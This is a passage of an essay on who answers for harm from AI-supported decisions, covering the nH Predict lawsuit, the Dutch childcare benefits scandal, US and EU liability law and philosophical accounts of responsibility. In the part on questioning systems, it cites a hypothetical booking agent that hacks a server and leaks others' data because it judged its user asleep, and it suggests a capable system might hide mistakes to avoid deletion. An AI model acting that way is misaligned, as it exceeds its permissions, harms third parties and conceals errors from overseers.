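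Two groups do this at naviHealth. Care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, follow patients through their stay. They may approve further coverage but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot tell whether a patient still qualifies, she refers the case to a medical director, a physician who makes the decision. UnitedHealth Group reports about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

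Since only a doctor can take coverage away, this protects patients as long as coordinators feel free to keep approving it. Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that in 2022 naviHealth gave its coordinators, whom the reporters call case managers, a target of keeping stays within 3 percent of the days that nH Predict projected. For 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1 percent. The target applied to each coordinator's patients as a group, so patients with a combined projection of 100 days could stay about 101 days in total. If one patient needed five extra days, the others would have to leave a total of about four days early for the coordinator to meet the target.

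Even if the estimates are right on average, chance alone would make many coordinators miss the target, because patients who recover quickly won't exactly balance those who recover slowly in any one year. Suppose a coordinator has 300 patients in a year, their projected stays average 17 days, and actual stays vary around the projections with a standard deviation of eight days. The average stay for all her patients will then have a standard deviation of 8/√300, or about 0.46 days, which is 2.7 percent of 17. More than a third of such coordinators would exceed the 1 percent limit in a given year through bad luck. To be safe, a coordinator would have to aim for stays somewhat shorter than the software projected.

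The evidence for how strictly naviHealth enforced the target comes mainly from three former employees, two of them anonymous. The third, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, told Ross and Herman that supervisors held her to 3 percent and later to 1 percent. She says naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing her performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. The company says that the target was one of several measures, and that supervisors looked into the reasons when an employee missed it. It denies that it rewards employees for using a tool to refuse care.

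UnitedHealth's central defence is that nH Predict helps people plan and plays no part in denials. It says medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient "without relying on nH Predict". Insurers similarly told Senate investigators that such tools did not have final authority over denials, according to a letter to the company from Blumenthal (2025), a senator who led the inquiry. But UnitedHealth Group acknowledges that coordinators use the tool to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still qualifies, though each coordinator sets the final schedule. So even by the company's account, the tool's estimate influences when someone considers whether to stop paying.

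Two cases reported by Ross and Herman suggest that nH Predict's influence went further. In 2020 it projected that Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare member with a broken leg, would need 15 days in a Wisconsin nursing home. The insurer ended her coverage a couple of days after the projected date, when staff still had to move her with a hoist. She lost two appeals before a judge ordered the insurer to pay in full. The timing could be a coincidence, or the insurer could have reviewed her case around that date. These explanations fit less well in the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, was a different company that had hired naviHealth. A naviHealth medical director cited the tool's estimate of 16.6 days when asserting that she no longer qualified, and payment stopped on day 17. Her case, from 2019, shows that a physician can make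 the decision and still rely on the estimate, although one case cannot establish what UnitedHealth's medical directors usually do.

The best-known allegation about nH Predict is also one of the weakest. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and their families allege that the tool has an error rate of 90 percent. They infer this from their claim, made "upon information and belief", that patients who appeal win more than 90 percent of the time. They also allege that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, but the study they cite covers insurance sold on the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces, which is a different product. Even if both figures were right, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win about 180 of those appeals. Nobody would have tested the other 99,800 denials, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so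 the tool's error rate could be far below 90 percent.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), gives better figures, which PALTmed (2026), a medical association for long-term care, summarises. The figures cover 19 companies that together insure 86 percent of Medicare Advantage members. In June 2024, these companies denied 12 percent of requests for admission to a nursing facility. Patients or their providers appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of those appealed. The reversal rate was 97 percent for requests that naviHealth processed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*.

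However, these were denials of admission, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for such reviews in May 2023. If so, the 97 percent figure is not evidence against the tool. It may be worse for the institution, because it suggests that naviHealth's reviewers could issue many denials without any help from nH Predict that were then overturned on appeal.

The patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in November 2023. Patients must normally go through every stage of Medicare's appeals process before going to court, and none of them had. Judge John Tunheim excused them from this requirement in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The patients alleged, and UnitedHealth denies, that the company issued a new denial whenever a patient won and paid the few claims that got near the end, so that no case could finish the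 process. If this is true, a patient can win every individual appeal without obtaining a judgment on the practice.

Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He kept two contract claims because UnitedHealth promised in its insurance documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions, and a court can examine whether it kept that promise. The court will therefore consider who or what made the decisions, but will not rule on whether the patients needed the care. UnitedHealthcare called the allegations unfounded, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

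In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over evidence including documents on the goals of nH Predict and on whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The company must also disclose how it evaluated and paid coordinators, what savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and what its internal AI Review Board did. It may withhold the source code and the underlying data. Most of the required evidence is about management, and no coordinator could have supplied it. The judge also cited a Senate report's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because the company adopted both together, the increase alone cannot show which of them caused it. The judge did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

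The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records the latest ruling, a procedural one from September 1, 2026, which allows UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the lawsuit. The company wanted to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which stops customers from claiming that they overpaid if a regulator approved the price. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients measure their losses partly by the premiums they paid for a service they say they did not get, so this defence could matter a good deal. Three days after the ruling, in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company again denied the main allegations. It also noted that the court had not certified a class, so the patients cannot yet sue on behalf of everyone in their position.

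### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

UnitedHealth disputes nearly every important point in its case, while the Dutch state eventually admitted that it had wronged tens of thousands of parents.

From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a risk classification model to check applications for childcare benefit, which helps working parents pay for day care. The model learned from past cases and scored each application for the risk that it was incorrect or fraudulent. Officials then manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that the officials who received a file were not told why it had scored so high.

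Officials, not the model, decided what happened next. Under the administration's strict reading of the law, parents who had made a small mistake, such as failing to document part of their own contribution, could have to repay the entire benefit for the year. Many owed tens of thousands of euros. If officials judged the mistake intentional or grossly negligent, they also refused a payment plan. Some of the best-known cases started with a fraud team rather than the model. The team had investigated a whole childminding agency and stopped its clients' benefits. People lost their homes and jobs. More than a thousand children of affected parents went into care, though it is unclear how often the debts were the reason.

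This supports the institutional view more strongly than a biased algorithm alone would. The bias was harmful, but an unbiased model would have led to the same ruinous demands against a different selection of parents. Only the administration, the ministers and the courts that approved its reading of the law could have changed the demands. In March 2017 one of the administration's own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised in a memo that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and parliament saw the memo only years later.

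A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and on January 15, 2021, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's entire cabinet resigned. This is the heaviest form of political accountability in a parliamentary system, but it did Rutte little harm. An election was already due two months later, his party won it, and he led the next government. Two other politicians fared worse. Menno Snel, the junior finance minister in charge of benefits, had resigned in December 2019, and his predecessor, Eric Wiebes, left the government for good.

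Officials faced few consequences. The tax administration's director-general stepped down in early 2020. In January 2021 prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, because the administration shared the state's immunity from prosecution and they saw too little reason to suspect individual officials of crimes. No official had stood trial by 2025.

Compensation has been expensive and slow. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wronged. In 2020 it had set aside about €500 million, but by 2022 it expected to spend more than €5 billion, and later estimates were higher. Nearly 70,000 people had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and the government accepted more than 40,000 of them as victims. In 2025, many were still waiting for a decision on losses above the basic sum. By then, the junior minister responsible for compensating them was Palmen, who had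 recommended compensation eight years earlier.

### The public pays, and individuals stay out of sight

A natural objection to institutional accountability is that it punishes the wrong people. These billions came from Dutch taxpayers, including the wronged parents, rather than from Rutte's ministers. In December 2021 the country's data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality data, but the fine only moved public money from one part of the state to another. When a company pays, the cost falls largely on shareholders, most of whom have probably never heard of the software.

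One reply is that the people who pay also received the savings. This works fairly well for a company. Ross and Herman estimated that UnitedHealth saves several hundred million dollars a year by limiting nursing home stays. If part of that came from refusing care it owed, shareholders who lose that part are only giving back money that should have gone to patients. The reply is weaker for the Dutch state, whose compensation bill is probably far larger than anything it saved. The better justification there is that the parents need the money whoever was at fault, and that a loss of this size does less damage when millions of taxpayers share it than when 40,000 families bear it alone. This justifies liability but gives no reason to expect that officials will be more careful next time.

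The other worry is that individuals hide behind the organisation. The nH Predict plaintiffs named three companies as defendants, and if those companies lose, the executives who approved the 1 percent target might pay nothing. An executive who expects this may treat damages as a business expense. The usual answer is that an institution that has to pay will discipline the people responsible, since it knows better than any court who they were. This is plausible when a coordinator ignored instructions, but much less so when the people who would order the discipline chose the system themselves.

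Shareholders have a partial remedy that has no close equivalent for taxpayers. They can sue directors and executives on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. UnitedHealth's investors have brought such a suit, separate from the nH Predict case, and their *Verified Amended Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) lists eleven individuals as defendants.

A lawsuit against an institution can also reveal which individuals were involved. The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to identify the people who developed nH Predict and the members of its AI Review Board. Patients would probably never have learned those names by suing one coordinator. Holding an institution accountable is therefore compatible with holding its members accountable, and it may be the only practical way to find out which of them made the important choices.

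### The American rule on policy or custom

None of this helps a victim who cannot sue the institution. A federal statute from 1871 allows people to sue those who violate their constitutional rights while using state authority, but not to get damages from a state or a state agency, such as a state police force. A plaintiff who sues a city under the statute has to trace the violation to the city's own policy or custom, because the *Monell* decision rules out vicarious liability.

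A written rule can satisfy this requirement, as can a decision by an official with final authority or a practice so widespread that it amounts to a rule. A plaintiff can also argue that the city failed to train its officers, but she must prove deliberate indifference to people's rights, which normally requires a pattern of similar violations. This is hard to prove. John Thompson spent 14 years on death row after prosecutors in New Orleans withheld evidence that would have helped him, and a jury awarded him $14 million. In *Connick v. Thompson* (2011), the Supreme Court overturned the award because he had not proved such a pattern.

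A reasonable argument for the rule is that a city controls its policies far better than it controls every officer on every shift, and it seems unfair to charge residents for conduct that the city had forbidden. The rule should also encourage cities to adopt good policies, but it may only encourage them to write good policies down without enforcing them. If Alain Vizcay Osorio sued the city of Florence over his arrest, the city could answer that Detective Kilmer had broken its policy on face matches, and Osorio would have to prove that detectives broke it routinely. That would be difficult if the police department never counted its false matches.

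Software may make it easier to show that a city had a policy, because buying facial recognition software and telling officers how to act on matches are official choices, while an officer's private prejudice is not. But a lawful choice does not by itself make a city liable for what its officers do. In *Board of County Commissioners of Bryan County v. Brown* (1997), a sheriff had hired a relative with a criminal record as a deputy, and the deputy injured a woman during an arrest. The Supreme Court held that the county would be liable for the hiring decision only if it had been plainly obvious that this man would use excessive force. By analogy, a city probably does not become liable just by buying imperfect software. It would have to disregard an obvious risk that its officers would arrest innocent people based on a match, and a supplier's warning that matches are only leads could help prove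 that the risk was obvious. Justice Stephen Breyer, in a dissent that two colleagues joined, thought the law had become so complicated that the Court should reconsider whether to exempt cities from vicarious liability.

Together with qualified immunity, the rule can leave a victim with nobody to sue successfully. Jager has immunity for arresting Killinger, so Killinger can now get damages for the arrest itself only if he shows that it followed from a Reno policy or custom. In defending Jager, the city's lawyers say that he was following protocol, which may help Killinger show this.

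## The view that the system or its supplier should answer

Killinger's lawsuit does not name the facial recognition software or its supplier as a defendant. Some philosophers argue that an AI system can itself be accountable, and lawmakers and courts in Europe and the United States have begun to hold suppliers responsible for their products. These ideas may conflict in practice, because a company could benefit from a rule that put the blame on its product.

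### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, distinguish being the source of a harm from deserving blame for it. They argue that software can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. In their account, an agent must be able to interact with its surroundings, change its state without an outside stimulus, and change the rules by which its state changes. It is a moral agent if its actions can also cause good or evil.

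They imagine two carers in a hospital who both respond to new information, choose between courses of action and revise their methods as they go. One kills a patient and the other cures her. One carer is human and the other is a machine, but an observer who knows only these facts cannot tell which is which. They conclude that if the human is a moral agent, the machine must be one too.

People can correct a machine without blaming it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* reports a comparison with dogs that explains this. A rescue dog can be the source of a good deed and a badly trained dog the source of a bad one, and an owner can correct either without thinking it responsible. People can likewise monitor and repair an artificial agent that behaves badly, disconnect it from the network or, at the extreme, delete it without a backup.

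A hospital should be able to switch off a faulty risk score without waiting for an inquiry into the conduct of the dozens of people who may have contributed to the program. This is the practical attraction of calling the system accountable, but the hospital can switch the score off without doing so, just as a carmaker can recall a brake. Floridi and Sanders use "accountability" to mean something close to causation with some conditions attached. Their definition identifies the source of a harm, whereas Bovens's requires an actor who owes somebody an explanation.

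Whether a program meets their conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features an observer considers. A spam filter seems to change its own rules to someone who sees only which emails it removes, but a programmer who reads the code sees one fixed procedure for learning. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) turns their idea against them, arguing that when a designer has fixed a program's rules, the designer bears full responsibility for what it does. Much decision-support software has rules fixed in this way. A face-matching network, for example, normally finishes its training before anyone buys it and learns nothing from the visitors it scans, so it would probably fail the condition about changing its own rules.

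According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Deborah Johnson objects more broadly that a computer system has no intentions of its own and that its behaviour reflects the purposes of its designers and users. If people treat the system as the wrongdoer, they may stop asking who allowed it to operate and who should make amends.

### Software compared with a company

A better argument for holding systems accountable starts with companies, which also have no minds in the ordinary sense. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) explains why people hold companies responsible, and its main example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the law concentrated on individuals, and nobody was held responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster.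 Holding the company itself responsible could have made up the difference. List thinks an AI system could in principle be responsible in the same way.

List recognises that a shortage of people to blame does not by itself make something else responsible. A hurricane may do damage for which no human is responsible, but the hurricane is not to blame either. To be fit to be held responsible, an entity must be able to judge what is right or wrong and act on those judgments, have reasonable access to the relevant information, and have control over its choice. A well-run company can meet these conditions through its ethics committee and compliance department, and outsiders can challenge its conduct by giving it reasons.

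List did not think that any AI system of 2021 met these conditions. Language models can now discuss the ethics of a case at length, so the deficiency is less obvious, but a system that produces a good moral argument may still not act on it. The control condition is the more serious obstacle for AI-supported decisions. UnitedHealth says that physicians decide when coverage ends, in which case nH Predict has no control over the outcome. The patients say that physicians merely follow the estimate, which would give the software more control but make the decision nearly automatic. The argument for making a system answer is weakest when a human decides. List also limits his argument to fairly autonomous systems and accepts that weaker ones may be no more than advanced tools.

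He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take full responsibility. As a fallback, he suggests strict liability, under which an owner or operator pays for harm even when not at fault. For now, then, responsibility under his proposal would still fall on people and companies.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that the demand for moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult to meet and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability can fill a gap only where there is an independent reason to hold the group responsible. This seems right about blame, since a careful hospital that contracts to pay for every software error does not become negligent by accepting that liability.

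### Questioning and punishing a system

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) draws on Bovens to treat accountability as a matter of information, discussion and sanction. These three elements can be used to test whether software could be the actor held accountable.

Software can be good at providing information. A log may record what happened more accurately than an officer's memory, and some newer systems also record their reasoning. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* gives the example of a personal assistant agent that is told to book a class at midnight, finds a server down for maintenance and hacks it, leaking other people's data. According to its reasoning record, the agent would normally have checked with the user, but concluded that she was asleep and the class might fill up. This record at least has the form of a justification, and it provides far more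 than a similarity score does.

But somebody has to keep such a record and hand it over. Kun gives the example of Houston's school district, which used a supplier's secret algorithm to rate teachers by their pupils' test results and relied on the ratings when deciding whom to dismiss. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software had arrived at a rating, and the people who could have explained it worked for the supplier. The teachers went to court, and the district stopped using the algorithm about a decade after introducing it.

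Discussion is harder. A doctor who concedes that they misread a medical file can remember the mistake when they read the next patient's. A chatbot can make the same concession, but this ordinarily has no effect on how it reads the next file unless someone has given it a suitable memory or changes the model.

Kun holds that accountability requires a sanction, and it is difficult to say what would count as one for software. Fines work on companies, even though companies cannot suffer, because they have money to lose and managers who want to avoid the next fine. Some critics' objection that machines cannot be punished because they cannot suffer is therefore too broad. But software has no money or managers of its own, and the managers who might respond to a fine work for the supplier or the customer.

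Modifying the software is therefore better understood as a repair. Kun treats improving the system as the purpose of accountability and sanctions as the means, but a repair can improve the system directly. A repair does not, however, make people take more care beforehand, as the expectation of a sanction does. The prospect of deletion does not make a face-matching program more careful. A much more capable system might anticipate deletion, but it might then hide its mistakes instead of avoiding them.

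When an authority does order a deletion, a company bears the loss. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The commission said Rite Aid's facial recognition had falsely flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid had to stop using the technology for security for five years and delete the images it had collected, along with algorithms developed from them. The order gave other retailers a reason to test their systems, because Rite Aid had lost something it had paid for.

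### Electronic persons and an insurance fund

A system could have something to lose if it were allowed to own property. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) observed that robots could not be liable under existing law, and argued that the traditional rules would fail when a robot made autonomous decisions because they would not identify anyone who had to pay. Its most discussed suggestion was that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused. It asked the European Commission to consider such a status "in the long run", as Out-Law News' *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws* reported, but the request had no legal effect by itself.

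Supporters compared electronic personhood to corporate personhood. A company can own assets, buy insurance and appear in court, but people don't take this to mean that it has human rights or can marry. List adds that the law can grant such a status purely because it is useful to people, though he suspects it would not be useful while systems have limited autonomy. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom List quotes, objected that manufacturers were trying to absolve themselves of responsibility for their machines. List replies that directors can still be responsible for what they do in a company's name, and that the same would apply to the people behind an electronic person.

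The history of company law gives Sharkey some support. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi sued its owner, who had allegedly split his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum $10,000 of insurance. New York's highest court held that the pedestrian could not sue the owner personally just because the company had too little money, but it allowed him to amend his complaint. An electronic person could resemble one of those companies and might have even fewer assets.

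The same resolution proposed compulsory insurance, which could solve the problem of payment, and a compensation fund. A fund could pay an injured person without a long dispute over which company's code was at fault. But the money would still come from suppliers, owners or their customers. The fund could work equally well without the electronic person, which would only be the name on the account.

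A badly designed fund could also make suppliers less careful. Suppose ten suppliers share its costs equally, and one of them could prevent €10 million of harm by spending €5 million on testing. Testing would save society €5 million overall, but it would reduce the supplier's own contribution by only €1 million, so the supplier would lose €4 million. If the supplier had to pay for all the harm its own product caused, testing would leave it €5 million better off. Premiums that depend on a product's safety record would restore much of this incentive, but the supplier would be the one responding to them. The resolution also raised the possibility of limiting the liability of those who paid into a fund, which would further weaken their incentive to prevent harm.

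People compensated by a fund also get no explanation. Someone who lost a job because of a faulty score might receive a cheque without learning what went wrong or whether the same software is still in use. The Commission did not take up electronic personhood. An expert group advising it concluded in 2019 that it was unnecessary, because existing people and organisations could answer for the harm, and the Parliament itself took a similar view in 2020.

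### Why suppliers might answer

Suppliers make many of the choices that determine how a system fails. A company that builds face-matching software chooses the training photographs and decides whether the screen shows only "100%" or an explanation of what the number means. The business ethicist Kirsten Martin, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that a company willingly takes on obligations when it sells an algorithm for a particular use. If it sells risk scores to courts, it has to understand what matters in a court's decision and answer for the biases its product brings there. The argument is less persuasive for uses the company never marketed, such as using a phone to set off a roadside bomb.

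Suppliers can also learn more easily than any single customer how often their products are wrong. Suppose one match in ten is false, and a small police department acts on 20 matches a year. The probability that all 20 are correct is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so roughly one in eight such departments would see no errors all year. A supplier with 500 such customers could pool their 10,000 matches and estimate the error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points, but only if customers report which matches turned out to be false. If the Peppermill's guards joked about the false alerts without telling the supplier, they may have known more about the errors than the supplier did.

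Pooling also spreads the costs. If the same software contributed to ten wrongful arrests a year and each cost $500,000, the supplier could cover them by adding $10,000 to each of its 500 annual licences, whereas a single town might struggle to pay for one. Buyers could also learn something about the risk from the higher price. Ordinary software contracts, however, tend to shield the supplier from liability. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum complained in the 1990s of "ownership without liability", where a company claims ownership of a program in its licence agreement but disclaims responsibility for how well it works.

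An audit of the hiring-software company pymetrics shows that outsiders can question a supplier effectively. According to Kun, the company tested every model before delivery against the four-fifths rule, an American guideline that each group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If a model recommended half of the men, it would have to recommend at least 40 percent of the women. In 2020 outside researchers examined whether the company had implemented the test correctly and whether demographic data had entered the training of its models. The company passed the audit, for which the researchers had agreed to give it 30 days to fix any problems before publishing them.

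A test like this can also catch the kind of discrimination that Herbert, the imagined personnel manager, could not see in individual applications. But the audit depended on the company's cooperation, its chief executive co-wrote the resulting paper, and publication was the only sanction available.

### Hilbert's five layers

Control over design does not give a supplier control over everything. A casino decides whose faces go on its list of banned visitors, and a customer may be able to lower the threshold for an alert. Martin Hilbert, a professor of communication at the University of California, Davis, proposed a way to divide responsibility among such choices in a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, he distinguishes five layers of human choice:

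- the objective, meaning what the developers want the system to optimise
- training and alignment, including the choice of data, architecture and feedback
- deployment, including the intended users, permissions and safeguards
- the user's instructions, including attempts to manipulate the system
- care after release, such as monitoring failures and responding to them

Hilbert would ask at each layer whose decision it was, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide the responsibility. In a case like Killinger's, the developer presumably chose to train the software to find similar faces. The casino decided to use it on everyone who came in and to call the police about a match. If the guard's account is right, the casino also failed at the fifth layer, and so did the supplier if it heard about the false alerts and did nothing.

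The scheme deals well with the excuse that nobody could have predicted a particular output. A company may be unable to predict which innocent visitors its software will flag, but it can foresee that it will flag some. Negligence law similarly requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. People can still disagree about how broadly to describe that kind of harm. Every supplier could foresee that "the agent might do something harmful", but few would have predicted that a booking assistant would break into a server.

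Hilbert identifies several obstacles to enforcement and offers no formula for dividing the blame. It may be impossible to separate the contributions of a company that supplied the data, another that trained the model and a third that modified it. The evidence lies inside opaque systems, the systems change after release, and litigation is slow. For the problem of evidence, he proposes a rebuttable presumption under which, once a foreseeable harm occurred, a company would have to show that it had taken adequate care. For harm that nobody can divide, he points to American hazardous waste law, which can make one polluter pay for an entire clean-up.

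### The new European rules on defective products

The European Union has enacted a version of some of these ideas in its revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The new directive expressly includes software, whether it runs on the customer's own machine or over the internet, and it covers AI systems. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

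A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and how any ability to keep learning after release might affect it. A manufacturer can remain liable for a defect that arises later from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, if the update was within its control. A customer who substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control can also become liable as a manufacturer.

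A wrong output does not by itself prove a defect. Suppose a program for reading breast scans misses 5 percent of tumours, its supplier has disclosed this, and the doctors it assists would miss 10 percent on their own. A patient whose tumour it misses has suffered a serious error, but the program may well be as safe as anyone was entitled to expect. Her claim against the supplier would be stronger if the program missed a much higher percentage of tumours in women with dense breast tissue and the supplier had not disclosed this.

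She would still need evidence, and most of it would be in the supplier's files. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the supplier refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely. The supplier can rebut each presumption. It may also have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time could not have revealed the defect, but member states can exclude this defence in some circumstances.

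The directive is much less help to people like Killinger. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Pure financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not support a claim by themselves. Someone in Europe who spent a night in jail because of a false match would have no claim under it for the lost liberty, though he might have one if the experience caused a recognised psychiatric illness. Parents who lost childcare benefits and applicants whom software rejected because of their race would have to rely on other laws. Among the cases so far, the directive best fits that of a patient whose health deteriorates after software contributes to an early discharge.

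In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover some of the remaining cases. It would have helped people bring fault-based claims under national law, including claims about discrimination. In certain circumstances, a court could have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement on it, and it did so later that year.

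The new product rules start on December 9, 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern products already on the market by then. Member states must write the new rules into national law by the same date. Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in September 2025. An EU directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so in a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive alone to sue a supplier.

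### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on suppliers concerns discrimination in hiring, which the European directive leaves out. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, in a federal court in California.

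American discrimination law mainly regulates employers, and Workday would not have been Mobley's employer. His lawyers argued that the law still covered Workday as an employment agency or as the employers' agent. An agent here is someone who acts on another's behalf, whether or not the software is an "AI agent". The relevant statutes cover employers' agents, and courts have applied them to outside firms to which employers delegated their traditional functions.

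In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but allowed the argument that it was an agent of employers to proceed. Employers traditionally screen applicants and reject some of them, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that they delegated this function to Workday. Lin distinguished Workday's software from a spreadsheet or an email program, which an employer might also use in rejecting people. On Mobley's account, the software recommended some candidates and turned others away rather than simply applying the employers' criteria.

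Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving mainly a claim of disparate impact, which concerns practices that disadvantage a protected group regardless of anyone's intentions. Disparate impact suits a claim against a supplier because Workday's software could have excluded older applicants without anyone at the company wanting it to.

In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action. People aged 40 or over could join if they had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and been denied a recommendation. Workday had argued that its customers used the software in too many different ways for their applicants to share one case. It had stated in its filings that its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications during that time. In July 2025, Lin extended the collective to applicants whom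 employers had processed with HiredScore, an AI product that Workday had acquired. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and neither ruling decided whether it does. A court can reconsider preliminary approval once both sides have gathered evidence.

The theory of agency has two advantages over holding the software itself accountable. Workday has money and records, and it can change the product for every customer at once. The theory also keeps employers accountable, because a company that delegates hiring to an agent remains liable for discrimination. The theory's weakness is that the supplier's liability depends on how much of the decision the customer has delegated. A supplier could try to avoid liability by calling its rejections "suggestions" and requiring a recruiter to click on each one, even if the recruiter never disagreed.

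### The reply that suppliers only give advice

Workday says that its customers make the hiring decisions and control the process. Suppliers in other fields can make a similar defense. A company that sells face-matching software can say its matches are only leads, and the company behind a diagnostic score can point out that a doctor signs the treatment plan. This defense is more plausible than Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was responsible for its own words, because someone else could have decided differently.

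European law partly supports the distinction between products and advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive likewise does not treat information as a product. A supplier might argue that a risk score is also information. However, the better view is probably that a score results from the operation of software, which is a product, whereas the newspaper only carried the columnist's advice. Courts have not yet settled the point.

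The American learned intermediary doctrine for prescription drugs is a closer parallel. A drug company normally fulfils its duty to warn of side effects by warning the doctor, who knows the patient and can weigh the risk. The doctrine assumes that the doctor can use the warning. If she knows that a drug can cause internal bleeding, she can ask about ulcers and watch for symptoms. But a detective who reads that a match "may be inaccurate" learns almost nothing about that match. He would need to know how often the software is wrong when it searches a database of that size with a photograph of that quality, and the supplier is usually better placed to find out.

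American regulation of medical software uses a similar idea. In 2016 Congress decided that some programs for advising doctors are not medical devices. One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the program. This seems a sensible limit on the suppliers' reply in general. The more a customer can check, the fairer it is to say that the supplier only gave advice. A supplier that keeps its method secret, or advertises that its product will save customers the trouble of reviewing cases, has a much weaker claim to have left the decision to them.

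Good advice about how to use a product does not excuse a defect in it, and a customer's mistake does not necessarily excuse the supplier's. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury in 2025 found both a driver and Tesla, which made his car's driver-assistance system, responsible for a fatal crash. Under the new European directive, a supplier that owes an injured patient compensation must pay her in full even if her doctor was also careless, though it may then try to recover part of the money from the doctor or the hospital.

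## Whether responsibility can go missing or is shared in full

Killinger, Mobley and the patients suing UnitedHealth all assume that somebody is responsible for what happened to them. Some philosophers argue that sometimes nobody is responsible for harm involving AI, because the operator, the institution and the supplier may all have a good excuse. Others argue that several parties can owe a full account of the same harm, even if none of them was at fault.

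### Matthias's argument from control

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the best-known argument that a machine can do harm for which nobody is responsible. He starts from a condition few people would dispute, that a person is responsible for something only if she had enough control over it, meaning she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.

With ordinary machines, somebody usually meets this condition. The operator knows from the manual what the machine will do, so she accepts responsibility for the results by using it. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame.

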